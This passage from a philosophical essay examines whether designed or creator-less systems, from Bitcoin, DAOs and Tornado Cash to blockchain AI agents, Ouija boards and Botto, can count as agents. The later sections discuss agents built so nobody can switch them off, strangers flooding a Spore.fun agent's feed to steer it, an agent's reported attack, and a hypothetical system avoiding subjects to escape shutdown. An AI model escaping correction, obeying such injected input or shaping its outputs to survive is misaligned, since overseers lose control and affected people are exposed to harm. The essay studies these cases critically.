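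The Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi notes extend this idea from meaning to agency. In their example, Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs a gun with strings so that it fires when anyone opens his door. He then builds an armed robot that compares visitors' faces with a database of friends, and that adds a face whenever Ted opens the door and talks to someone in normal tones. One day it shoots a substitute postman. The notes conclude that punishing the robot would make no more sense than punishing the strings, because both have only the agency they derive from Ted. They argue that an agent must have original agency, and that anything designed and programmed has only derived agency. Since every machine is designed and programmed, no machine can be an agent. On this view, a machine that learns from rewards derives its agency from whoever gives the rewards, and the designer should get the credit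 for any surprising behaviour.

The example relies heavily on the fact that punishing the robot seems silly, which shows at most that the robot isn't responsible. Nobody would put a guard dog on trial for biting a postman, but the dog still bit him, even if Ted had trained it to. The argument also assumes that design can supply only derived agency, which is the point in dispute.

Dennett attacked a similar premise in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and have to spend the intervening years in a hibernation capsule. You build a robot to carry the capsule around, find energy and keep out of danger. Other people's robots will be competing for the same supplies. Since you can't foresee what yours will meet, you have to let it make its own plans, and some of them may not suit you. On Searle's view, the robot's aims are only derived from yours. Dennett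 replies, borrowing from Richard Dawkins, that our aims are derived too, because they come from natural selection, which built us as survival machines for our genes. If our aims can still be our own despite that origin, it is hard to see why the robot's aims can't be its own.

A defender of Searle can say that our aims are our own because they came from natural selection, which never wanted anything, whereas the robot's aims are borrowed from you because you wanted it to protect you. This is a version of the "no ventriloquist" test. It has the strange result that if a second robot with the same circuits had assembled itself by chance, its search for energy would be its own while the first robot's was borrowed, even though both would do the same things for the same internal reasons.

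The comparison with written words also seems fairly weak, because a shopping list keeps depending on its readers for its meaning. If everyone forgot the language, the list would no longer be about milk, whereas the robot would keep looking for energy even if everyone forgot about it.

Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, gives a further reason to take the states of a made machine seriously. Scientists study two boxes joined by a wire. One button on box A always turns on a red light on box B and another always turns on a green one, but the string of bits sent down the wire is different every time. Box B turns out to contain an ordinary supercomputer with a huge program and database. One button sends statements that are true according to A's database, the other sends false ones, and B checks each against its own database. Nobody could say what all the red-light strings had in common without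 considering what they meant. Searle could still insist that this meaning came from the boxes' builders, but it would help to explain what the boxes do even when the builders are absent.

### Lives that someone else planned

Design might also threaten agency if it succeeds too well. Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), concerns a designer in a deterministic universe who foresees what her creation will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* roughly defines determinism as the claim that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens.

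Mele's argument begins with a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which fertilised egg would grow into someone who will bring the event about, assembles it from atoms, and places it in a woman named Mary. Thirty years later, Mary's son Ernie is a sane, well-informed and self-controlled man. He thinks the matter over, judges that it would be best to act, and does what Diana planned.

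1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie and someone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

To support the second premise, Mele imagines a twin universe in which the same zygote arises naturally and Ernie lives the same life. Ernie has no say in either universe over where his zygote came from or what the laws of nature are. Mele is undecided about the first premise, so he does not endorse the conclusion.

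Compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, have several replies. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, starts with a couple who conceive Ernie because their contraception fails. Their not wanting a child is plainly irrelevant to whether he is responsible for something he does at thirty. Fischer thinks it would still be irrelevant if they had wanted a child, or even if they had conceived him so that he would do that very thing. Replacing the couple with Diana would then change nothing. Someone who starts with Diana may reach the opposite conclusion, and Fischer thinks the result is a stalemate, because the argument gives no reason to start with one case rather than the other.

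Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If it is determinism alone, only people who already think determinism rules out freedom will accept the first premise. If it is determinism together with Diana's plan, then ordinary people differ from Ernie in an important way, and the second premise is false. If it is the plan alone, Ernie should still be unfree in an undetermined world. Kearns describes such a world, where Ernie runs a small risk of becoming incapacitated every few seconds but happens to escape it and does everything Diana intended. Mele's defence of the second premise fails there because it relied on both Ernies being determined. Mickelson suggests that Ernie's trouble is instead luck in how he was constituted, which everyone is subject to whether or not determinism is true, because nobody creates himself.

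These replies concern Ernie's freedom, and the story already assumes that he is an agent. Mele describes him as deliberating and acting on his judgement, and if he didn't act, there would be no action to call unfree. So a designer could plan someone's whole life in advance without making a puppet in the sense that the necessity claim requires. Kearns notes that Mele also hesitates to call Diana's work manipulation, because Ernie didn't exist when she did it. That fits Dennett's distinction between making a thing and controlling it, although a designer as well informed as Diana gets the result she wants either way.

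Derk Pereboom's four-case argument begins with an operator and removes him step by step. In each case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. His motives fit his character, he endorses them, he would have responded to sufficiently different reasons, and he can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Various compatibilists have thought these conditions sufficient for responsibility.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a radio-like technology. They press a button just before he begins to think about White, which makes his reasoning so selfish that he is certain to decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.
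2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They do not interfere afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly to reason in the same way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no case differs enough from the one before it to make him responsible. If so, ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible either. Buckareff divides compatibilist replies into hard-line and soft-line. In hard-line replies, compatibilists accept that the cases are alike but insist that Plum is responsible even in the first. In soft-line replies, they look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes.

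Buckareff takes the soft line further. He argues that the neuroscientists take over Plum's decision-making much as Peacocke's neurophysiologist took over a body's movements, so Plum doesn't decide to kill White at all. If this is right, Plum loses his agency as well as his freedom in the first case, but not in the fourth, where nobody guides the process.

That seems too strong for the case as Pereboom (2017) tells it in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*. The neuroscientists press the button before Plum starts to deliberate and then don't interfere. They are more like someone who slips him a drug that makes him callous for an hour. He would have an excuse, but most people would say that he still decided to kill her. Buckareff's argument works better for a version in which the neuroscientists guide the deliberation throughout.

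Pereboom doesn't think the manipulators' presence matters. He argues that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had formed by chance did to him what the neuroscientists do. If he is right, removing a ventriloquist doesn't restore what the ventriloquist took away. But Pereboom's scepticism is about whether people deserve blame and praise. He agrees with Dennett that people would shape, control and cause their actions in robust ways even if determinism were true.

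### Does design excuse machines but not companies?

Courtenage applies this line of thought to machines. On his account, someone is responsible for an action only if they control it, intend it and know what harm it may do. Companies can meet these conditions through their policies, plans and voting procedures. Courtenage thinks a machine is never responsible for what it does, even if it seems to meet the same conditions, because its designers decide what it will want and how it will choose. He compares this with what Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control, in which someone secretly gives you the beliefs and desires that will lead you to do as they wish. You would do what you wanted and still not be responsible for it.

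Companies have designers too, the founders who write their purposes and rules. Courtenage exempts companies because they consist of people whose wills the founders didn't design, whereas a machine is only associated with its users and developers. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its members care about rivers. The company's will supervenes on theirs, meaning that it could not differ unless something about the members differed. Design therefore settles only part of what a company wants, and Courtenage holds that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total.

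Plum's case is a problem for that last step because many people excuse him, even though the neuroscientists leave most of his character alone and only make him more selfish on one occasion. If partial manipulation can excuse a person, Courtenage needs another reason why it can't excuse a company.

Courtenage also needs to explain how his view applies to companies and DAOs whose members can't change the rules. He argues that randomness wouldn't free a machine from its design, because it settles only which of the available options the machine takes, not which options there are. The same is true of voting in a DAO whose program offers two options and can never be altered. The voters may have free will, but the designer still decides what the DAO can do. Courtenage rejects the natural solution of limiting the exception to collectives whose members can revise the options. He says the power to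 revise is only an effect of the members' free will and isn't what makes the collective responsible.

The exception is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an artificial agent by removing people. On Courtenage's account, a collective avoids being its designers' puppet only because of the people in it. If Abraham's voters are part of Abraham, it might qualify while they keep voting but would stop qualifying once it no longer needed them. If they are merely its users, Abraham is a machine and never qualified. Either way, the independence Kogan hopes it will have after thirteen years would count against it.

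Courtenage allows that a machine could become responsible if its designer's influence were weak enough, just as parents and teachers influence us without taking away our responsibility. He imagines a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from the happy people it meets. He doesn't say how weak that influence would have to be. But he denies that a machine could become responsible by rewriting its own program, because he thinks the original program would govern every revision. That argument may also rule out responsibility in people, since a person who sets out to become less selfish has to start from a character that other people helped to form.

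Courtenage's conclusion is about responsibility. He describes designed machines as intentional agents whose choices other people have determined in advance, so even if he is right, his argument doesn't support the view that having a designer prevents a system from acting.

### Someone standing by

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes a man, Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it became clear that Jones was going to decide against it, Black would make sure Jones did it anyway. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

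Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. A well-known objection concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story seems to assume determinism, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) makes a different objection, that Frankfurt has not shown responsibility to be consistent with determinism merely by separating responsibility from control.

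Neither objection is a reason to think Jones didn't act. Black contributed nothing to what happened, and everything else would have happened the same way without him. Yet by Dennett's definition Black seems to control Jones, at least over this one choice, because Black can get whichever result he wants. Jones is then an agent with a controller, and his case refutes the necessity claim more cleanly than the soldier's does, because Jones isn't following anyone's orders.

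Courtenage has a similar example in which the intervener leaves more options open. X wants Z to suffer and will step in only if Y looks likely to spare Z. Y is free to ruin Z's reputation or empty his bank account, and can be responsible for either as long as Y wanted to do it. Courtenage would excuse Y if X had tampered with Y's mind so that Y could not conceive of leaving Z alone, because X would then have interfered with how Y chooses and not just with what Y is able to do.

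Nous Research's standard, that nobody can prove a system acts freely while someone is able to control it, is therefore stricter than agency requires. Whether a system is a puppet depends on what the people around it did. To find out how far MJ Rathbun's attack was the agent's own doing, one would look at the instructions and prompts its operator had given it beforehand, not at whether the operator could switch it off. Proof that nobody *could* interfere is still useful, because it would also prove that nobody *did*. But a complete and trustworthy record of everything people had sent to the system could show the same thing, even if several of them could have shut it down.

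Philip Pettit's work gives a reason not to dismiss unused power altogether. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that being free means being safe from domination, so that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices as they please. On Pettit's view, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because he acts only with the master's permission. By the same reasoning, Jones is less free than he thinks.

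This claim is about freedom and doesn't carry over to agency. The slave is unfree, but he still cooks, argues and plans his escape. Only something that makes choices can be unfree in Pettit's sense, so a homeowner who can turn off her heating whenever she wants doesn't dominate the thermostat. If a system is an agent, a developer who can override it might dominate it, so the ability to override it can't show that it isn't an agent.

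Unused power can also change what someone does. Jones is unaffected because he knows nothing about Black, but the slave may flatter his master and avoid certain subjects to stay in favour. A useful question about any system is therefore whether it would have produced the same outputs if nobody had been able to override it. If it avoids a subject because its developers would otherwise shut it down, they have influenced it without using that power. This is influence by threat, though, and people who give in to threats still act, as the bank employee did when he gave up the combination.

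## Does running on without its creators make a system autonomous?

The test's first premise is that a system runs without its creators, which is easy to confuse with running without people. Bitcoin's creator left about fifteen years ago, but many people still keep it running, and some of them have much more influence over it than others.

### Bitcoin without Nakamoto

Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin in January 2009. Its blockchain is a record of payments, and people called miners compete to add the next block of payments to it. A miner wins by finding a number that, when put through a fixed formula together with the block, gives a result below a set threshold. Miners can only find one by guessing an enormous number of times, which uses a lot of electricity. The winner receives newly created bitcoin (50 per block at first, 3.125 since April 2024) and fees from the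 people whose payments are in the block. Other computers on the network reject a block that breaks the rules, so a miner who cheats pays for the electricity and earns nothing.

Miners therefore don't need to know Nakamoto or care about the project, as long as they expect the coins to be worth more than the electricity. Nakamoto, whose identity nobody has established, stopped posting in public in December 2010. The following April, Nakamoto told another developer about having moved on to other things, and then fell silent.

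In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), the cryptographer Ralph Merkle called Bitcoin the first example of a new form of life. "It lives because it can pay people to keep it alive", he wrote, and it would survive even if a nuclear war destroyed half the planet. He thought nobody could change, corrupt or stop it. The only realistic way to kill it, he thought, would be to make it so useless that nobody would pay for it, because it could then no longer pay people to keep it running. He expected people to build other digital creatures in the same way, perhaps including a government.

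Merkle has a point about the payments. Most machines stop when their owner stops paying for them, whereas Bitcoin's own rules create the reward that keeps miners working. The rest of his description is too strong. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoin, although the intended limit was 21 million. Nakamoto released a corrected program within hours, miners installed it, and they built a new version of the record without the false coins. People also stepped in after Nakamoto had left. In March 2013 one version of the software accepted a block that another rejected, and the record split in two. Developers persuaded large miners to go back to the older version and abandon the blocks they had added since.

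### Who steers Bitcoin?

Bitcoin began with far fewer people than its design assumed. In *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization* (2022), Blackburn, Huber and colleagues studied Bitcoin from its launch to February 2011, when one bitcoin first reached a dollar. One person can use any number of Bitcoin addresses, so they looked for signs that several addresses had the same owner, such as patterns in the supposedly meaningless strings that the mining software generated. They checked their results against forum posts that revealed who owned which address. The method joined 2,978 of 2,982 pairs of addresses with the same owner and separated 13,221 of 13,308 pairs with different owners.

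Blackburn and colleagues found that just 64 miners produced most of the early bitcoin, 2.7 million coins in all. Nakamoto alone seems to have mined about 1.1 million of them. An earlier estimate had put the early community at about 75,000 participants.

Concentration matters because a miner with more than half of the network's computing power can rewrite recent history. The network's computers accept the version of the record with the most work behind it. Such a miner could pay for something, secretly build a longer version in which the payment never happened, and publish it to get the coins back. Nakamoto could often have done this during the first eleven months, and the researchers count 28 other miners who seem to have had the chance at some point. One of them could have done it during five six-hour periods in October 2010. The researchers found no sign that anyone did.

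Their evidence for most of these opportunities is runs of blocks, which luck can also produce. They count any stretch of six or more blocks in which one miner won most of them, but a miner with a steady 30% of the computing power would win at least four out of six about 7% of the time. Their estimate of how decentralised the network really was is sturdier, because it compares the runs with what chance would produce. If *P* equally powerful miners compete, the chance that one of them wins all of the next six blocks is

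*P* × (1/*P*)⁶ = 1/*P*⁵.

With 64 equal miners, a run of six consecutive blocks by the same miner would begin about once in twenty thousand years, compared with about once a month with five miners. The actual runs, excluding Nakamoto's, matched those expected from 4.9 equal miners. So in its first two years, Bitcoin depended on a handful of people choosing not to cheat, as well as on its rules.

Mining has since become an industry, and most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pool's operator usually decides which payments go into a block. The developer b10c (2025), in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, found that six operators were assembling more than 95% of all blocks. Several smaller pools appeared to be passing on AntPool's blocks under their own names, and if they were, AntPool's group controlled about 40% of the computing power in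 2023 and early 2024. The six largest pools had less than 65% between them in May 2017, when pooled mining was at its least concentrated.

Foundry leads Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*, ahead of AntPool, which belongs to Bitmain, the dominant maker of mining machines. Hashrate Index's newest figures give Foundry 27%, AntPool 21% and F2Pool 17%. According to D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, three pools together held a majority over the past week, month, quarter and year.

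Three operators acting together could therefore do what none could do alone, but not indefinitely. Foundry doesn't do any mining itself, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026). Its customers own the machines and could point them at a different pool. Even a majority of miners could not award themselves extra coins, because everyone else's computers would reject the blocks.

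A handful of developers, called maintainers, decide which changes go into Bitcoin Core, the program that most of the network's record-keeping computers run, but they can't make anyone install it. When a new version in October 2025 relaxed a limit on passing along payments that carry unrelated data, many people protested by switching to a rival program, Bitcoin Knots. Bitcoin's creator has gone, but people still operate it and bargain with one another over what it does.

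### How Ethereum took back the stolen money

According to Hassan and De Filippi's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2021), some people regard Bitcoin as the first DAO, although the term now usually means an organisation built from smart contracts. The first of these to attract wide attention was an investment fund called The DAO, which opened on Ethereum in 2016. Its makers promised something transparent, efficient, fair and democratic (DuPont, 2017). They also advertised its code as unstoppable. Investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million.

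In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the program, which paid out withdrawals before it updated the investor's balance. By requesting the money repeatedly before the update, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a separate account. Nobody could alter the program, but its rules kept the money in that account for several weeks, which left time to debate a response. Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software with a one-off change that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted this version on 20 July. A minority refused because they thought code should be final. Their version of the record, which does not reverse the theft, survives as Ethereum Classic.

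Hu and Fangting (2026) use the episode in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* to illustrate how hard such programs are to stop, since halting one took a contested change to the entire network. The DAO's program was "unstoppable" only in the sense that no individual could stop it; enough people could do so by agreeing to run different software. Ethereum executes programs as written only while its participants keep choosing software that does so.

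Their power to intervene undermines the idea that Ethereum is a machine running by itself. But it doesn't prove that Ethereum isn't an agent, any more than Black's power over Jones proves that Jones isn't one.

### Worms and wills

Some programs come closer to that picture. In January 2003 someone released Slammer, a 376-byte worm, or program that copies itself from one computer to another. It sent itself to random addresses and reached about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Nobody has identified its author, who included no way to send it further instructions. Security companies were still detecting it in 2016. The owners of the infected machines supplied the electricity without meaning to help. Slammer satisfies both premises of the test about as well as anything could. Yet it spread at random, as dandelion seeds do, and did not decide to attack any particular bank.

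A defender could set Slammer aside because it makes no statements or decisions. But wills and trusts do produce decisions, often long after their makers have died. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker, died in 1831 and left most of his fortune to found a boarding school for poor white orphan boys. When Black boys applied in 1954, the trustees turned them away because of the will, and the school admitted no Black pupils until the courts forced it to in 1968. The trustees were responsible for enforcing the rule, but it was still Girard's more than a century after his death, and nobody would say that the trust had formed its own opinions about race.

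An absent maker can still be the ventriloquist, like the dead programmers of Block's machine. The more the maker settled in advance, the more of the system's behaviour is the maker's. Girard left his trustees little choice about whom to admit. A founder who told trustees only to relieve suffering would leave them nearly everything to decide, and a hundred years later the decisions would be mostly theirs. Bitcoin has some decisions of each kind. The reward for miners halves about every four years because Nakamoto wrote that into the program, while whoever assembles a block, such as a pool operator, chooses the payments in it. Neither the schedule nor the choice of payments looks like a decision made by Bitcoin itself.

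### Keeping going and keeping oneself going

Merkle could object, correctly, that a will, unlike Bitcoin, does nothing to sustain itself. A system persists if it keeps operating after its makers have left, but it maintains itself only if its own activity produces the conditions it needs to continue existing.

Self-maintenance is not enough for self-direction, which means acting on aims of one's own. A fire has burned in the coal seams under Centralia, Pennsylvania, since 1962. It maintains itself because burning coal ignites the coal beside it. Engineers tried several times to put it out and gave up. Nobody controls the fire, but it has no aims. Self-direction can also exist with very little self-maintenance, as when a patient who needs a ventilator decides to sell her house.

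Bitcoin maintains itself partly through people. New coins pay for mining, mining makes the record trustworthy, and a trustworthy record makes the coins worth having, but only as long as people want them. A chain letter that promises money to anyone who passes it on spreads with people's help in much the same way, and it can circulate for years after its author has forgotten it. Bitcoin is more sophisticated than a chain letter because it makes mining easier when miners leave, and Barandiaran and colleagues, among others, treat self-maintenance as part of agency. But self-maintenance can't be all that agency requires, because a fire also maintains itself and isn't an agent.

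### Programs that nobody owns

An American court has had to decide how to treat programs that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pool people's deposits so that outsiders can't tell which withdrawal belongs to whom. In May 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the main pools. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. Six users then sued the Treasury.

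The law allowed the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person or organisation had an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable pools were not property. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of these pools, and the North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions. The judges also rejected the Treasury's argument that the pools were contracts or services. A contract needs two parties, and they saw no second party here. They regarded the code as a tool for providing a service, not as a service.

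The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a month later a district court barred it from enforcing them. The ruling did not protect the developers from prosecution. A Dutch court had already sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges.

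Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, use Tornado Cash to separate two problems in governing such systems. In an "accountability gap", nobody can find a person to hold responsible. In an "incapacitation gap", the authorities can find and punish someone, but the system keeps running. Tornado Cash has an incapacitation gap, because the pools kept working after Pertsev's sentence. The authorities still had some influence, since the sanctions sharply reduced traffic by deterring the businesses through which people reached the pools.

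The judges found that nobody controlled the pools, but that is no reason to call the pools agents. Owning a person is ruled out because it would wrong her, whereas the court's reasoning treats the pools like sunlight, which nobody can own because there is no way to fence it off. The pools themselves can't exclude anyone either. A pool pays whoever presents a valid proof of a deposit, even a thief, and it can't make exceptions or change its terms. When the developers made the code unchangeable, they gave up control over it, but they also fixed everything the pools would do from then on. Tornado Cash therefore resembles Girard's will, except that no court can rewrite it.

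### Agents that nobody can switch off

A language-model agent on the same kind of infrastructure is harder to judge, because its makers haven't decided every response in advance. *Sovereign Agents*, also by Hu and Rong, introduces the term "agentic sovereignty" for an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources when the infrastructure it runs on prevents anyone from overriding the agent. This sovereignty comes in degrees, because an agent may have sole control of its money while a social network can still suspend its account.

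Hu and Rong distinguish sovereignty from autonomy, which they treat as close to running unattended. An agent on a rented server may run for weeks without instructions, but it isn't sovereign, because the company that owns the server can shut it down at any time. A program that follows rigid rules on a blockchain can be highly sovereign but barely autonomous.

If this is what sovereignty is, it can't turn something into an agent. Suppose someone moves a program from a rented server to a sealed processor on a decentralised network. Fewer people can now stop it, so it is more sovereign, but it performs the same calculations and gives the same replies. If it wasn't an agent before the move, it isn't one afterwards. Hu and Rong come close to saying this when they describe sovereignty as a relation between an agent and its infrastructure rather than an intrinsic property of the agent.

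Builders don't always distinguish being hard to stop from governing oneself. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Rong and Yuhan Liu interviewed thirteen people who had deployed decentralised agents and analysed ten public talks. One builder called self-sovereignty "the next level after autonomous", as if being harder to stop were a further stage of governing oneself.

The interviews also suggest that many of these agents are less independent than they sound. One interviewee pointed out that the language models and the logic connecting them run off the blockchain. Another said that most agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. A third considered the builders legally responsible for an agent because "we control its liveliness". A sample of thirteen people, recruited through known developers and their contacts, can't establish how common this dependence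 is, but the interviewees had little reason to understate the independence of their own agents.

The Spore.fun experiment shows how design can replace an operator. According to *Sovereign Agents*, even the developers cannot terminate an agent once it is running. Yet one builder told interviewers about adding a kill switch that stops an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Both statements can be true if the switch works automatically. Nobody would then decide to stop a particular agent, but the developers would still have set the condition every agent must meet to survive.

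Many of the interviewees trusted decentralised agents because they distrusted people, who might steal the money or secretly change the program. But language models also make mistakes, and the security measures that prevent tampering also prevent anyone from correcting them. Adversaries flooded the social media feed of one Spore.fun agent with messages until it wrongly identified a certain token as its own. Shutting out the official operator had left the agent open to steering by strangers, who could become its new ventriloquists.

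A human-operated kill switch would make such errors easier to contain, but it would bring back the controller that the builders wanted to remove. One interviewee suggested human counsellors who could veto risky actions. Ayrey considered putting Truth Terminal's assets into a charitable trust, with a board of trustees to guide it. Hu and Rong would build limits into the infrastructure, so that the limits work even when there is nobody to punish. They recognise that this raises the question of who has the authority to choose the limits.

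Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* gives perhaps the best reason to think that a maker's absence could matter to agency. It is speculative design about a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. Without an heir, an agent that earns enough to pay for its computing would go on trading after its owner died. If it went bankrupt, anyone could revive it decades later by topping up its account. With nobody to correct it, its behaviour would drift as its memory filled up and new models replaced old ones, and behaviour that brought in money would tend to survive. Hu and Fangting argue that the owner's objective would eventually no longer describe what the agent does, and that in the only sense that matters for behaviour, the agent "develops purposes of its own".

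If Dennett is right, natural selection gave people their aims without intending anything, so it isn't enough to reply that nobody would have intended those purposes. But selection also favours worms that spread faster, and a faster Slammer would still have no aims, so the agent would need some way of forming aims and acting on them. The purposes in this story would also come from the drift rather than the owner's death, since the same thing would happen if the owner were alive and held every key but never checked the account.

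## If no one person wrote the output, who is its author?

If a system passes the test, a picture or sentence it produces could still have several human authors, as the *Communist Manifesto* has Marx and Engels. It could have no author at all, like a path that walkers have worn across a field. Or the system itself could be the author. The test works only if the last answer is right, but its premises fit all three equally well, because they rule out only a single person being in charge. The system could also be one coauthor among several. Defenders of the test therefore need more than the absence of a single human author to show that the system wrote the output.

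### The Ouija board

A Ouija board has the alphabet, the digits and the words "yes", "no" and "goodbye" printed on it. Two or more people rest their fingers on a small pointer and ask a question. The pointer slides from letter to letter and sometimes spells a sensible answer. The players often feel that they are following the pointer rather than pushing it, and many conclude that a spirit is moving it.

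The usual explanation is ideomotor action, in which thinking of a movement is enough to make someone begin it without meaning to. *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience* describes how people who hold a weight on a string and expect it to swing may well make the small movements that set it swinging, even after being told to keep it still. According to *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory*, the Ouija pointer amplifies these tiny movements. The players don't feel they intended the result, so they credit it to someone else.

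Gauchou, Rensink and Fels (2012), in *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*, showed that people can move a Ouija board's pointer without realising they are doing it. They recruited 27 students who had never used a Ouija board. Each student answered 80 yes-or-no questions on a computer, such as whether Buenos Aires is the capital of Brazil, and marked each answer as known or guessed. Then the student sat at a Ouija board with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Once the student was blindfolded, the partner stopped touching the pointer, and the student answered 16 questions alone. Afterwards, all the students said they had only been following the pointer, and they were surprised to learn that nobody else had been moving it. Several had suspected that their partner was working for the researchers, because the pointer moved so well.

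The study is better known for another result. Among the 21 students with usable data, answers marked as guesses were right 50% of the time on the computer and 65% of the time on the board. Gauchou and colleagues concluded that the hand can express knowledge that the person can't consciously reach. This is doubtful. The experimenter read out the questions and placed the student's fingers on the pointer, so an experimenter who knew the answers could have given hints without meaning to. FORRT's *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*, an entry in a database of replications, records only one attempt to repeat the result, which used a pendulum instead of the board and failed. But the students' mistake about who was moving the pointer doesn't depend on how accurate the answers were.

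*Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions* (Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar finding about facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper held the hand of a client with a communication impairment and tried to detect what the client wanted to type. In a 1993 experiment, researchers played different questions to the helper and the client through headphones. The typed answers matched the helpers' questions. A helper could sincerely deny controlling the output while producing every word of it, so the makers of a system can't establish the test's second premise just by reporting that nobody felt in control.

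With two players, it is possible that neither produces the whole message. Andersen and colleagues fitted eye trackers to 40 volunteers, in pairs, at a Ouija conference. Each pair used the board normally for about ten minutes, and also moved the pointer deliberately to "yes", to "no", and to spell BALTIMORE. The researchers wanted to know whether players looked at a letter before the pointer reached it, which would suggest they knew where it was going. After excluding one-step answers such as "yes", they analysed 143 answers from the normal sessions. Of these, 67 made sense, such as HENRY in reply to a request for a first name, and 76 did not, such as STACW.

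A player's chance of looking ahead to the next letter was 37.9% lower in normal play than in deliberate spelling, and 21.3% lower when the researchers counted only answers that made sense. Players got better at looking ahead as a word went on, by roughly 5% with each letter. Andersen and colleagues infer that the first letters are more or less random and that each one narrows the possible words, so players increasingly expect the same letter and unknowingly push towards it.

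Imagine that a twitch carries the pointer to H. One player vaguely thinks of Henry and the other of Helen, so both lean a little towards E. The pointer then wobbles closer to N than to L and stops at N. Now the second player expects HENRY as well, and the last two letters follow easily. Neither player decided on Henry, although together they supplied all the force and all the knowledge of names. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. There are about 11.9 million five-letter strings, so even if 10,000 of them were words or names, random letters would spell one only about once in 1,200 tries.

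The eye-tracking evidence for this account is suggestive but not strong. Andersen and colleagues emphasise that in meaningful answers, at least one member of a pair looked ahead about as often as a single person did when spelling on purpose, but a pair has two chances to look ahead. If each player independently looks ahead at 40% of letters, at least one of them will do so at 64%, without either influencing the other. A player who sees the pointer heading for R may also look at R without having pushed it there. In some pairs, one player may have done most of the steering, knowingly or not.

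If the account is right even some of the time, the board passes the "no ventriloquist" test in those sessions, because the company that made it is absent and neither player controls what it spells. Restricting the test to outputs we would ordinarily attribute to a person wouldn't exclude the board, since it produces language. But the board is a sheet of cardboard, and even players who believe in spirits credit the message to the spirit rather than the board. The sufficiency claim is therefore false. Someone could reply that the system is the board together with its players, but then the players do all the thinking in it, and the natural description is that two people accidentally made a word together.

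### How Botto makes a picture

The program Botto is a harder case because, unlike the board, it does a great deal of the work itself. The German artist Mario Klingemann conceived it and designed its software, and it has been making pictures since October 2021. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, in *Botto*, described its weekly cycle in 2022:

1. A program combines random words and sentences into prompts.
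2. An image model turns the prompts into about 4,000 pictures.
3. A "taste model", which has learned to predict how people will vote, picks out 350 of them. It includes some oddities so that Botto doesn't get stuck in one style.
4. Holders of a cryptocurrency called BOTTO see the pictures two at a time and choose between them. A holder with more tokens can cast a stronger vote.
5. The winning picture becomes an NFT, a unique blockchain token that serves as a certificate of ownership, and goes to auction.
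6. The votes retrain the prompt generator and the taste model, which changes the pictures in later weeks.

By then Botto had sold 42 works for about $2.5 million. The project at first used the proceeds to buy and destroy BOTTO tokens, which made the remaining ones scarcer. Voters now receive 40% of the auction revenue, according to *BIP-100*, a 2026 proposal to the DAO that governs Botto. They therefore have a reason to vote for the picture they think will sell, which may not be the one they like best.

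Nobody edits Botto's pictures or writes prompts for particular ones, though its makers did add a few hand-picked prompts to get the process going. Simon Hudson, who leads the DAO, told Sleek's *Inside the BottoDAO* that people often ask why they can't prompt Botto themselves. He thinks that would go against its autonomy, and he describes Klingemann's role as a kind of guardianship that keeps Botto from becoming a tool.

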